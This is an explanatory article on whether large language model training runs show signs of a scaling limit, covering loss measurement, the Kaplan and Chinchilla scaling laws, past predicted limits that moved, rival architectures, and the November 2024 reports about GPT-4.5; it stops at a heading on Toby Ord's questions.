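# Are large AI training runs showing signs of a scaling limit?

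## How loss, compute and a scaling limit are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. It has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large body of text and code, producing a base model. Later training teaches the base model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

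Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by using more computation to train them, with larger networks, more text, and more chips running for longer. They measure this training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training Gopher, a model DeepMind presented in 2021, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Since 2024 critics have argued that scaling is becoming less worthwhile. Some mean that each improvement takes more compute than the last, which has been true from the start. Others make the much stronger claim that the transformer, the network design (architecture) behind nearly all large language models, is close to a level that it cannot pass with any amount of compute and data, though another architecture could. That limit would be an architectural wall. Telling such a wall apart from the ordinary rise in compute per improvement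 requires a quantity that changes smoothly as compute grows, and the pretraining loss is one.

### From a sentence to a loss

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and the only number that counts for the loss is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", let each word be one token, and suppose a model gave these (invented) probabilities:

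| Text so far | Next word | Probability given to it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | is | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| Paris is | the | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Paris is the | capital | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Paris is the capital | of | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Paris is the capital of | France | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The last column adds up to about 4.07, and dividing by five gives a loss of 0.81. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave "capital" a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.40 would score 0.73. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.3, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.3 equally likely words. The loss is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy".

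Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. As a reference point, a model that assigned equal probability to every token would have a loss of 10.8.

Researchers have to measure loss on text the model never trained on. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that a network could memorize its training examples and look perfect on them, with no guarantee that it would do well on new ones. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens from training.

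Per-token losses are comparable only if they come from the same text split into the same tokens. If another model's vocabulary splits "capital" in two, the total loss for the sentence can stay at 4.07 while the average per token drops to 0.68, even though the predictions are no better. One solution is to divide the total by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same however the text is split. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) uses this measure to compare its model, Chinchilla, with Gopher on a collection of texts called The Pile.

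### The scaling law

Train a series of models with more and more compute, plot the held-out loss of each, and the points fall close to a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. Its common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss floor, which the curve approaches but never passes. For an ideal predictor, the floor would be the unpredictability of the text itself. A sets how far the loss is above the floor at a given compute, and the exponent α sets how fast that distance shrinks as compute grows.

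Kaplan and colleagues fitted the curve without a floor and found an exponent of 0.050. They saw no departure from the trend at the top of their range, but noted that the curve had to level off somewhere because language is not fully predictable.

Compute alone hides a choice. The same budget can buy a large network that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a law that separates the two:

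L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A and α now describe the effect of model size and differ from the A and α in the compute law. The N term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the D term is the loss added by training it on finite text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16 and its loss is 1.94, which is lower because Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

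Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, which connects the two forms of the law. If one picks the best N and D for every compute budget, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives the resulting compute exponent as αβ/(α+β). With the Chinchilla values, that is about 0.15. This isn't directly comparable with Kaplan's 0.050, because Kaplan's exponent applies to the whole loss and Chinchilla's only to the part above the floor. The floor's exact height is uncertain, since a refit by the research group Epoch AI puts it at 1.82.

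### Diminishing returns are part of the law

With an exponent of 0.050 and no floor, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Four successive tenfold increases would lower a loss of 3.00 to 2.67, 2.38, 2.12 and then 1.89. The last increase uses a thousand times as much compute as the first and lowers the loss by about 70% as much. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. On the Chinchilla fit, halving the distance to the floor takes about ninety times the compute.

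Published graphs tend to hide how steeply compute must rise to lower loss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls the steady fall in loss on Kaplan and colleagues' plots deceptive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues did, however, state openly that a power law means diminishing returns.

A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in test scores. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.06 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One pair of models can't establish how much a given drop in loss raises scores, but it is a reason not to assume that an 11% cut in loss makes a model 11% better.

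So a shrinking gain is not evidence of a limit. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made this point in November 2024 in the comments under Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, a post by the economist Scott Sumner. He wrote that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start," and that developers had used the measured rate of decline to plan their models. The relevant sign would be a result worse than the power law had forecast. His note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* defines "diminishing returns" the same way.

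This confusion still appears in the literature. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) plots accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against training compute, finds that the curve flattens towards about 95%, and calls this a wall. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so any such curve has to flatten, and the paper does not show a model falling short of a forecast. It also uses Hoffmann's 0.34 as the exponent for compute, when it is the exponent for model size.

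### Signals of a limit

Five observations would count as signs that something beyond the expected slowdown is going on:

- A large run ends with a higher loss than a law fitted to smaller runs had forecast.
- The exponent flattens, so that each tenfold increase in compute removes a smaller share of the loss above the floor than the increase before it.
- Loss keeps falling while scores on tasks stand still.
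- Scores stop rising with more reinforcement learning (RL), the later training in which a model produces attempts at tasks and is adjusted towards those that score well, or with more inference compute, the computation spent on longer reasoning or on many attempts at an answer.
- Improvements to the training recipe dry up, the recipe being the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the selection of data and the settings of a run.

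A loss above forecast is the clearest of these signs, provided that the forecast came from runs with the same recipe and the same held-out text. Part of any shortfall is due to chance. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. If a model the size of Chinchilla varied as much, the formula implies that offsetting a 0.02 increase in loss would take about 1.7 times the compute, so a miss of that size would be weak evidence of a limit. It also matters how far the forecast extends beyond the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) raises the question of how much one can trust such fits several orders of magnitude beyond it.

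It is hard to establish that a scaling exponent is falling, because a loss curve can flatten while the exponent stays the same. If the Chinchilla law holds exactly and the whole loss is plotted on logarithmic axes without subtracting the floor, the slope appears to fall from about 0.067 at a loss of 3.0 to about 0.020 at a loss of 1.94. Real curves also bend for other reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range and got three different projections. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) needed a floor and two separate power-law terms to describe their runs, which used models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

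A better test for a scaling limit is whether the loss curve has changed shape. Loss that was nearing a limit would decay exponentially towards its final value and soon stop falling. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares exponential and power-law fits on its own small-scale experiments. For loss against the amount of data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's in every case. The same comparison would be useful for large runs.

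Loss and task scores can diverge because loss averages over every token, and most tokens don't affect whether a proof is correct. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether performance would keep improving as loss fell. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy and also checks its conclusions on tasks. Flat scores don't necessarily mean that models have stopped improving, since a test on which they already score near the maximum can't show much further progress.

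The evidence on RL and answer-time search consists of task scores plotted against compute. One common score is coverage, or pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Neither RL nor answer-time search has a floor set by the entropy of text.

The compute multiplier is the useful number for comparing training recipes. It is the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new one needs. Ferbach and colleagues report a multiplier of up to 1.4 for a new optimizer over a tuned version of AdamW, a standard optimizer, and the advantage held or grew as models got larger. Several rival optimizers also beat AdamW, but their advantage shrank as models got larger, so a gain measured at small scale can vanish at larger scale. A small percentage cut in loss can also be equivalent to a large increase in compute. On the Chinchilla exponent,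 a recipe that cuts the loss above the floor by 10% is equivalent to doubling compute.

### Four causes that look alike

Each of these signals could come from the architecture, the data, a lack of money or hardware, or faulty measurement. All four causes can produce the same flat line on a graph, but each has a different remedy and takes a different comparison to identify.

Researchers can test whether an architecture causes a scaling limit by training two architectures on the same text over a wide range of compute. A better result at one size is not evidence of a limit, because the better architecture may just need less compute by a constant factor. Evidence of a limit requires one architecture's loss to level off even with more compute and data, while the other's keeps falling below that level. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design, on the same text.

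A fit to a single architecture can't separate the entropy of natural text from the limits of that architecture. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the fitted constant E as the entropy, on the assumption that a large enough transformer could learn everything else. If no transformer could learn some regularity in language, E would include the resulting extra loss, and the formula would fit just as well. Only another architecture with a lower loss would reveal that E was too high.

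Researchers disagree somewhat about how a change of architecture can affect the scaling law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that architecture and details of the data change only the law's coefficients, not its exponents, and that the compute exponent is one sixth (about 0.17). That is between the 0.15 of the original Chinchilla fit and the 0.18 that follows from Epoch AI's refit. If the hypothesis is right, a better design saves the same share of compute at every scale. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), however, notes that exponents can depend on how the network learns and on how researchers prepare the data. The hypothesis remains unsettled, and a compute multiplier that kept growing with scale would be evidence against it.

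**Data.** The architecture stays fixed and the supply of text changes. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, which carry a data penalty of 0.25, so by the formula no network trained on that text could get its loss below 1.94, however large it was. Chinchilla reached about that loss with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. Someone who kept enlarging Gopher on the same text would have seen the loss flatten and might have blamed the transformer, when fresh text would have lowered the loss again. Repeated text helps less than fresh text, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses a version of the formula in which repeated tokens and surplus parameters are worth less and less.

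A lack of money or hardware can prevent larger training runs even if the scaling curve still holds. To check for this, one can plot loss against the compute each run actually used, rather than its release date or version number. Gwern raised this possibility for the disappointing models of late 2024. He wrote that each GPT generation had used around a hundred times the compute of the previous one, so subtle gains would be no surprise after only a tenfold increase. On the Chinchilla fit, loss falls from 1.94 to about 1.86 with ten times Chinchilla's compute, and to about 1.81 with a hundred times.

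Developers also accept a higher loss on purpose. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers go far beyond that ratio to get a smaller model that is cheap to run. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would use the same compute as Chinchilla, but by the formula its loss would be about 0.02 higher. It would look slightly disappointing on a plot of loss against compute, but only because of a commercial choice.

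An apparent scaling limit can be the result of faulty measurement. To check, one has to repeat the measurement with the same text, the same tokens and properly tuned settings, and see whether the limit is still there. During training, developers gradually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that if this schedule is more than 25% too long for the run, the final loss is clearly worse. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models and read off losses partway through, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. That contributed to their advice to put most new compute into larger networks and relatively little into more text. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested both recommendations at 10^21 FLOP. Their network of 2.8 billion parameters finished with a lower loss than the network of 4.7 billion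 that followed the earlier advice.

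## The LSTM plateau and two predicted limits that moved

Before the transformer, the standard network for modelling language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and updates a summary of the earlier text after each token. The summary is a set of numbers whose size is fixed, so it can hold only a limited amount of information. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares the current token with every earlier token in the context (the text the model can process at once) and draws information directly from the relevant ones.

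Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and plotted the loss separately for each position in the context. LSTMs did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage, but they levelled off within about 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving through the whole context. Larger transformers also did better than smaller ones at every position except the first.

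Loss normally falls with position because the earlier text reveals the subject, the style and the people involved. Suppose a name in the first sentence appears again 600 tokens later. An LSTM can predict it only if some trace of the name has survived 600 updates to a fixed-size summary, each of which added new information. A transformer can look up the name in the earlier text. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes the same constraint in Mamba, a recent network that also compresses the past into a fixed-size state, and calls it a "hard informational bottleneck".

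*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) had earlier measured how much context trained LSTMs use by cutting off the more distant text. When the models were given only the last 150 tokens on one dataset, or the last 250 on another, perplexity was 1% worse than with all the preceding text. Changing the training settings changed the perplexity but not the amount of context the LSTMs used, which averaged about 200 tokens.

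### What changing the architecture can prove

Kaplan and colleagues tested LSTMs and transformers on the same text, and the transformers predicted the later tokens better. Text from more than 100 tokens back therefore contained useful information that the LSTMs failed to use. Without the transformer results, the LSTMs' flat curves could have meant that this earlier text contained nothing that helps to predict the next word, so no model could do better. A shortage of data can't explain the difference, since both networks had the same amount.

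The test is conclusive only if a rival does better. If none does, the remaining loss could be the unpredictability of the text, the rivals could share the same weakness, or it may be that nobody has tuned them properly yet.

The result also depends on what is held equal. Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers by number of parameters. They also tried recurrent transformers, which apply the same parameters several times, and found them slightly better than ordinary transformers at equal size but slightly worse at equal compute. The equal-compute comparison is the relevant one for a question about returns to compute.

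Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the compute that LSTMs and transformers need to reach the same loss, using tiny models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. This growing factor means that the LSTM's scaling exponent is lower, since the factor would have stayed the same if the exponents were equal.

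The size of the difference follows from the scaling law. If each network's loss above the floor is A·C^(−α) with compute C, reaching a distance d from the floor takes (A/d)^(1/α) compute. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's then grows as d shrinks, at a rate set by the difference between their values of 1/α. Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9, which puts the two losses 3.4 and 2.5 above it, and they measured an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer. An LSTM exponent of about 0.067 would produce the two gaps in compute. Halving the distance to the floor would then take about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and more than 30,000 times with an LSTM.

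The LSTM is the best-known example of an architectural wall, but the only wall it hits is that it stops benefiting from more distant text. Its average loss keeps falling with compute, at least in these small models, though the compute needed to lower it further grows much faster than it does for the transformer. This result is provisional because Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and say that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap.

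They also undid four changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, including its activation function and its encoding of word order. The scaling exponent barely changed. This fits the proposal in *Neural Scaling Universality* that design changes alter only a scaling law's coefficients, but the LSTM result is evidence against it. Apparently most improvements save a constant share of compute, and a few save a larger share as scale increases.

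### Kaplan's predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues made the first forecast of a limit for transformers in the 2020 paper that established the transformer scaling law. They noticed that two of their formulas would eventually contradict each other.

One formula forecasts the loss of a model trained with the best use of its compute. The other gives the lowest loss that a network of any size can reach with a limited amount of text:

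L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

C is in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. D is the number of tokens.

What connects the two is the paper's advice to put most new compute into a larger network, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73. That left the amount of text to grow only as C^0.27, starting from about 20 billion tokens at one petaFLOP-day. Putting this into the second formula gives a lower limit on the loss that falls as C^(−0.026), because 0.095 × 0.27 is about 0.026. The forecast loss falls as C^(−0.050), nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, so sooner or later it has to drop below the limit:

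| Compute (petaFLOP-days) | Compute (FLOP) | Text (tokens) | Loss forecast from compute | Lowest loss the text allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 × 10^19 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 8.6 × 10^21 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 × 10^25 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The two formulas contradict each other in the last row. One predicts a loss of 1.33, but the other implies that no network trained on the same text can get below 1.49. The formulas cross at around 10^4 petaFLOP-days and a loss of about 1.7, for a model that Kaplan and colleagues put at roughly a trillion parameters. They warned that these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The warning was justified, because using the more heavily rounded constants printed elsewhere in the same paper moves the crossing to about 10^5 petaFLOP-days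 and a loss of 1.5.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws had to fail at or before this point. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark where transformers reach their best possible performance, having extracted all the reliable information in natural language. The loss of 1.7 would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of text. This forecast extrapolated far beyond their largest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

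The conflict depended on the advice about how to divide compute between parameters and text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found in their Chinchilla experiments that the two should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as C^0.5. Kaplan's data limit would then fall as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the forecast loss. If everything else stays the same, the crossing moves from 10^4 petaFLOP-days to around 10^39. This is not a forecast, but it shows how much the predicted limit depended on one exponent. In Hoffmann's formula, the loss can't cross the data limit, because the loss always includes the full penalty for limited text.

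The 2020 paper's separate analysis of overfitting (when a model fits its training text at the expense of new text) implied that the amount of text should grow with compute as C^0.54. Under the paper's recommended way of spending compute, the amount of text would grow with only about half that exponent. Kaplan and colleagues took the mismatch as a sign that the laws would break down. In hindsight, the recommendation was wrong, and the 0.54 was close to Hoffmann's answer.

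The learning-rate schedules described earlier partly caused the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues list other causes identified in later research. Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers. This table makes up a larger share of a small network than of a large one, so leaving it out makes the best network size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. The team had also used the same warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises, for runs of every size.

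The limit would have been real for anyone who followed the advice. Under the 2020 constants, Chinchilla's compute budget would go to a network of about 500 billion parameters trained on only 180 billion tokens. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for that model and 1.94 for Chinchilla. As with Gopher, training a smaller network on more text would have lowered the loss without a change of architecture.

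Developers have since trained well past the predicted breakdown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is about 23 times the compute at which Kaplan's formulas contradict each other, and more than twice the upper end of the stated uncertainty. Using that much compute doesn't by itself prove that the loss stayed on its trend. The stronger reason to discard the forecast is that correcting the division of compute removes the contradiction behind it.

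### The mixture-of-experts cutoff

A second forecast concerned mixture-of-experts models, a variant of the transformer in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small router sends each token to one or a few of them. The model can have a very large number of parameters but use only a fraction of them on any token, so adding experts requires little extra compute.

Clark and colleagues (2022) found in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* that routing reduced the loss at every size they trained, but by less as the underlying network grew. Their fitted law predicted that the benefit of the best routing method would reach zero at a network size of around a trillion parameters, and that an ordinary transformer would be the better choice beyond that size.

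The fit covered only models trained on the same amount of text. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski and colleagues (2024) increased the amount of text with model size and found instead that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models widened with scale. They attributed the earlier cutoff to undertraining. When models grow but the amount of text stays fixed, both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models end up with far too little text, and the shortage affects mixture-of-experts models more because they have more parameters to train. They also varied the size of each expert, which developers had usually matched to the ordinary layer it replaced, and found that this size was almost never the best choice.

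It is less certain how quickly the advantage grows, if it does. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models themselves. From their reading of other studies, they treat the gain as a constant factor of about two in compute, which would still mean no cutoff.

Both forecasts failed because the supply of text was kept too low as the network grew. The curves still fitted the experiments well, so a good fit offers little protection against this kind of error. Before accepting a predicted limit, one should ask which quantities the experimenters held fixed or scaled by a rule, and whether a developer would have to do the same.

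### Today's transformer against its rivals

Researchers can look for a plateau in the transformer the same way they found the LSTM's, by comparing it with newer designs and checking whether any has an advantage that grows with compute.

One candidate is the diffusion language model, which starts from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and refines all of it in parallel over several steps, instead of generating text from left to right. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of diffusion model and a conventional left-to-right model on the same text with the same tokens, at five compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. For masked diffusion, which starts from blanks, the loss fell with compute at a rate comparable to the conventional model's, but matching that model took about 16 times as much compute, or 14 times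 with an improved training objective. The factor was about 23 for Duo, which starts from random tokens, and about 32 for Eso-LM, which combines masked diffusion with left-to-right generation.

Similar exponents and a constant handicap mean that diffusion models neither catch up with conventional ones nor fall further behind. The range of compute is narrow for such a conclusion, though, since the largest budget is only about 17 times the smallest. Duo's factor of 23 is larger than that, so no Duo model in the series should have matched even the best conventional model at the smallest budget, and the figure relies on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. Researchers also can't calculate a diffusion model's loss exactly, so they report an upper bound, and part of the gap may not be real.

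This experiment is an imperfect test of the transformer because all of the diffusion models were also built from transformer layers. The experiment changed the training objective and the order in which the models predict tokens. It does show that loss can be a poor guide when comparing different kinds of model. Sahoo and colleagues also trained versions with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens. The conventional model scored higher on all six multiple-choice tests, but after further training on school mathematics problems, Duo solved 65.8% of a test set and the conventional model solved 62.9%.

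The xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, presents a more direct challenge. Like the original LSTM, it reads text in order and carries a fixed-size state, but its state is much larger and it can process a training text in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a transformer of the Llama 2 type, a design Meta published in 2023. The study included 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at equal compute across the whole range.

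The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less compute, although it resembles the LSTM story in reverse. When Beck and colleagues plotted the losses of the best xLSTMs and transformers against model size, the points fell close to a single line. The xLSTM does better for the same total compute because it passes information along the text with less compute than attention needs, which leaves more for a larger network. That is a real advantage, but it gives no sign of a loss that transformers can't reach.

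The xLSTM's reduction in computation may also shrink in larger models. Kaplan estimated the ratio of a transformer's context-dependent computation to the rest of its computation as the context length divided by twelve times the network's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). With the 8,192-token context that Beck and colleagues mostly used, this ratio is about 67% at a width of 1,024 and 8% at a width of 8,192. If the xLSTM leads only because it processes context with less computation, its lead should narrow as networks get wider, unless contexts get longer too. Beck and colleagues found that its advantages increase with context length.

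There are reasons to be cautious about the result. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. They trained both architectures with a recipe derived from that of a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, and this recipe may suit the transformer less well. They also used a plain transformer, without a mixture of experts.

Still, judging by the xLSTM, a fixed-size memory doesn't prevent a network from matching a transformer's average loss at these scales, so the original LSTM's plateau must have come partly from its particular design. But a model with a good average loss might predict most words well from nearby text and still fail on the few that depend on a detail thousands of tokens back, as the LSTM did much earlier in the text. Beck and colleagues leave tests on long-context tasks to future work.

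Developers can also build hybrids, which use attention in some layers and a recurrent mechanism in others. Beck and colleagues review earlier research that found that several recurrent designs scaled about as well as transformers and that hybrids could do better. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) includes a scaling study of this kind, with models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters and five compute budgets from 2 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

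A twentyfold range like that one would reveal a difference in exponent as large as the LSTM's but could easily miss a smaller one. When compute grows by a factor of 20, the ratio of two models' losses above the floor changes by about 8% if their exponents are 0.093 and 0.067, but by only 3% if they are 0.15 and 0.16. For models about one nat above the floor, 3% is 0.03 nats, barely more than the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to chance. Yet after a millionfold increase in compute, the model with the 0.16 exponent would have a 13% lower loss above the floor.

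All of these comparisons used far less compute than the largest training runs. The largest compute budget in the xLSTM study is less than 1/200 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an architecture with a better scaling exponent may offer little advantage at small scale, or even do worse there. A laboratory that tests new designs only on small models could therefore reject one that would overtake the transformer at larger scale.

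## GPT-4.5 and the claim that pretraining had stalled

The comparisons between architectures stop far below the scale of the largest commercial runs, and developers publish little about those runs. Outsiders therefore had little evidence for judging the reports in November 2024 by The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters that larger pretraining runs were no longer improving models as much as before. According to Tech Brew's summary of the reports, *Top AI models may have hit a wall*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all seemed to be getting diminishing returns from their next flagship models.

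### The reports of November 2024

The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected Orion, the model later released as GPT-4.5, to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used or tested it said it beat earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One of them said it was better at language tasks but might not be better at coding. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good text for the smaller gain, and said that filling the gap with AI-generated text made the new model too much like the old ones.

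These were impressions from unnamed people, and even if they were accurate, they don't indicate a limit. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas Gwern gave a hundredfold increase for earlier generations. With a compute exponent of 0.15, a hundredfold increase removes about half of the loss above the floor. A further tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left, or 15% of the original amount. The improvement expected from the scaling law was therefore less than a third as large as the previous one, so a run exactly on trend would have disappointed anyone who expected another jump like GPT-4's.

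Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling, said the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, but "plateaued" appeared in a paraphrase. In the remarks Reuters quoted directly, he called the 2010s the age of scaling and said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", which is a view about research priorities. He also had a commercial reason to play down the importance of scale, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its rivals.

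Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, told Tech Brew that "we're seeing a sort of saturated performance at the pre-training level" and that she saw more room for improvement in post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining. The article gives no figures for either claim.

### The release of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as OpenAI's largest model and a step forward in scaling up both pretraining and post-training. It was not a reasoning model (one trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering), and Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports.

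Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, came closest to saying publicly whether the run met its forecast. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked him whether adding similar amounts of compute and data still brought the same returns, and Chen said it did. He explained that OpenAI projects a new model's performance from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 was the point at the next order of magnitude.

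Chen's claim contradicts the press reports, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it. He didn't give the projection or say which measure of performance he meant, and elsewhere in the interview he counted both efficiency improvements and extra compute towards an order of magnitude. "The same returns" could also describe a power law, on which each tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by the same fraction. The absolute gains would then shrink each time, so Chen and the disappointed employees could both have been right.

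The numbers he did give were preference rates. People preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, an earlier and much cheaper OpenAI model, about 60% of the time for everyday use and almost 70% for productivity and knowledge work. A rate of 50% would mean no preference. These rates compare finished products that also differ in post-training, so they can't show how much the larger pretraining run contributed.

The price is better documented. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which is 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. He thinks the model's abilities did not justify the cost of running it. He also calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" because, he says, nobody cared about the release and Altman soon stopped talking about imminent superintelligence. Neither point shows that the model missed its forecast loss, since a model can reach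 that loss and still be worth less to customers than it costs to run.

### The team's own account

In April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team discussed the training run in a recorded talk. Two second-hand accounts of the talk are Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, and Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by a company that sells model-training software. The project began about two years before the talk and at times took up almost all of OpenAI's effort. The team aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4.

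The team was upbeat about whether the loss had met expectations but gave no numbers. One member said that scaling laws "keep going and probably keep going for a long time". Another said that some changes made during the run had helped more than expected, and the team was also surprised by how differently parts of its work had scaled. According to Weights & Biases, the team's main measure was loss on internal text kept out of training, such as OpenAI's own code. The team therefore had the comparison that would have shown whether the loss met expectations, but OpenAI published no loss for GPT-4.5 until November 2026, in the series of figures that the next section examines.

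The changes made during the run complicate even that comparison, because a forecast from smaller runs assumes that the training recipe stays the same. If the team improved the recipe partway through and the final loss matched the forecast, the improvement might have made up for a shortfall.

Faults can instead make a run look worse than the scaling law predicts. The GPT-4.5 run had a bug in PyTorch, the software library OpenAI used for training, in a simple function that adds numbers. The bug occurred only on a rarely used code path, and it produced several symptoms that looked like separate problems until an engineer fixed one line. Weights & Biases describes the result as silent correctness failures, in which the computation continues but some of its answers are wrong. Neither account gives the bug's effect on the loss. A team that never found such a bug could easily mistake its effects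 for a scaling limit.

The team's most important claim was that "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". Compute had grown faster than the supply of good text. A larger network can't reduce the data penalty, so a developer short of good text has to find more of it or get the model to learn more from each token, which the team called data efficiency.

The team expected to improve data efficiency in steps, "10% here 20% there", as developers had earlier done with compute. Ten gains of 20% would together make a text worth about six times as much, which would cut the data penalty by 40% given Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28. The team saw room for much larger gains because they estimated that language models are about 100,000 times less data-efficient than people.

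In the talk, one team member came close to describing a limit of the transformer architecture, praising its use of data but saying there was "a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain" from that data. If that is right, the shortage of text is partly an architectural problem, because a different design might learn more from the same text. However, the remark was about what a transformer can learn from a given amount of data, not about a limit that holds however much data it has, and the team didn't report a rival architecture that did better.

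### Toby Ord's three questions

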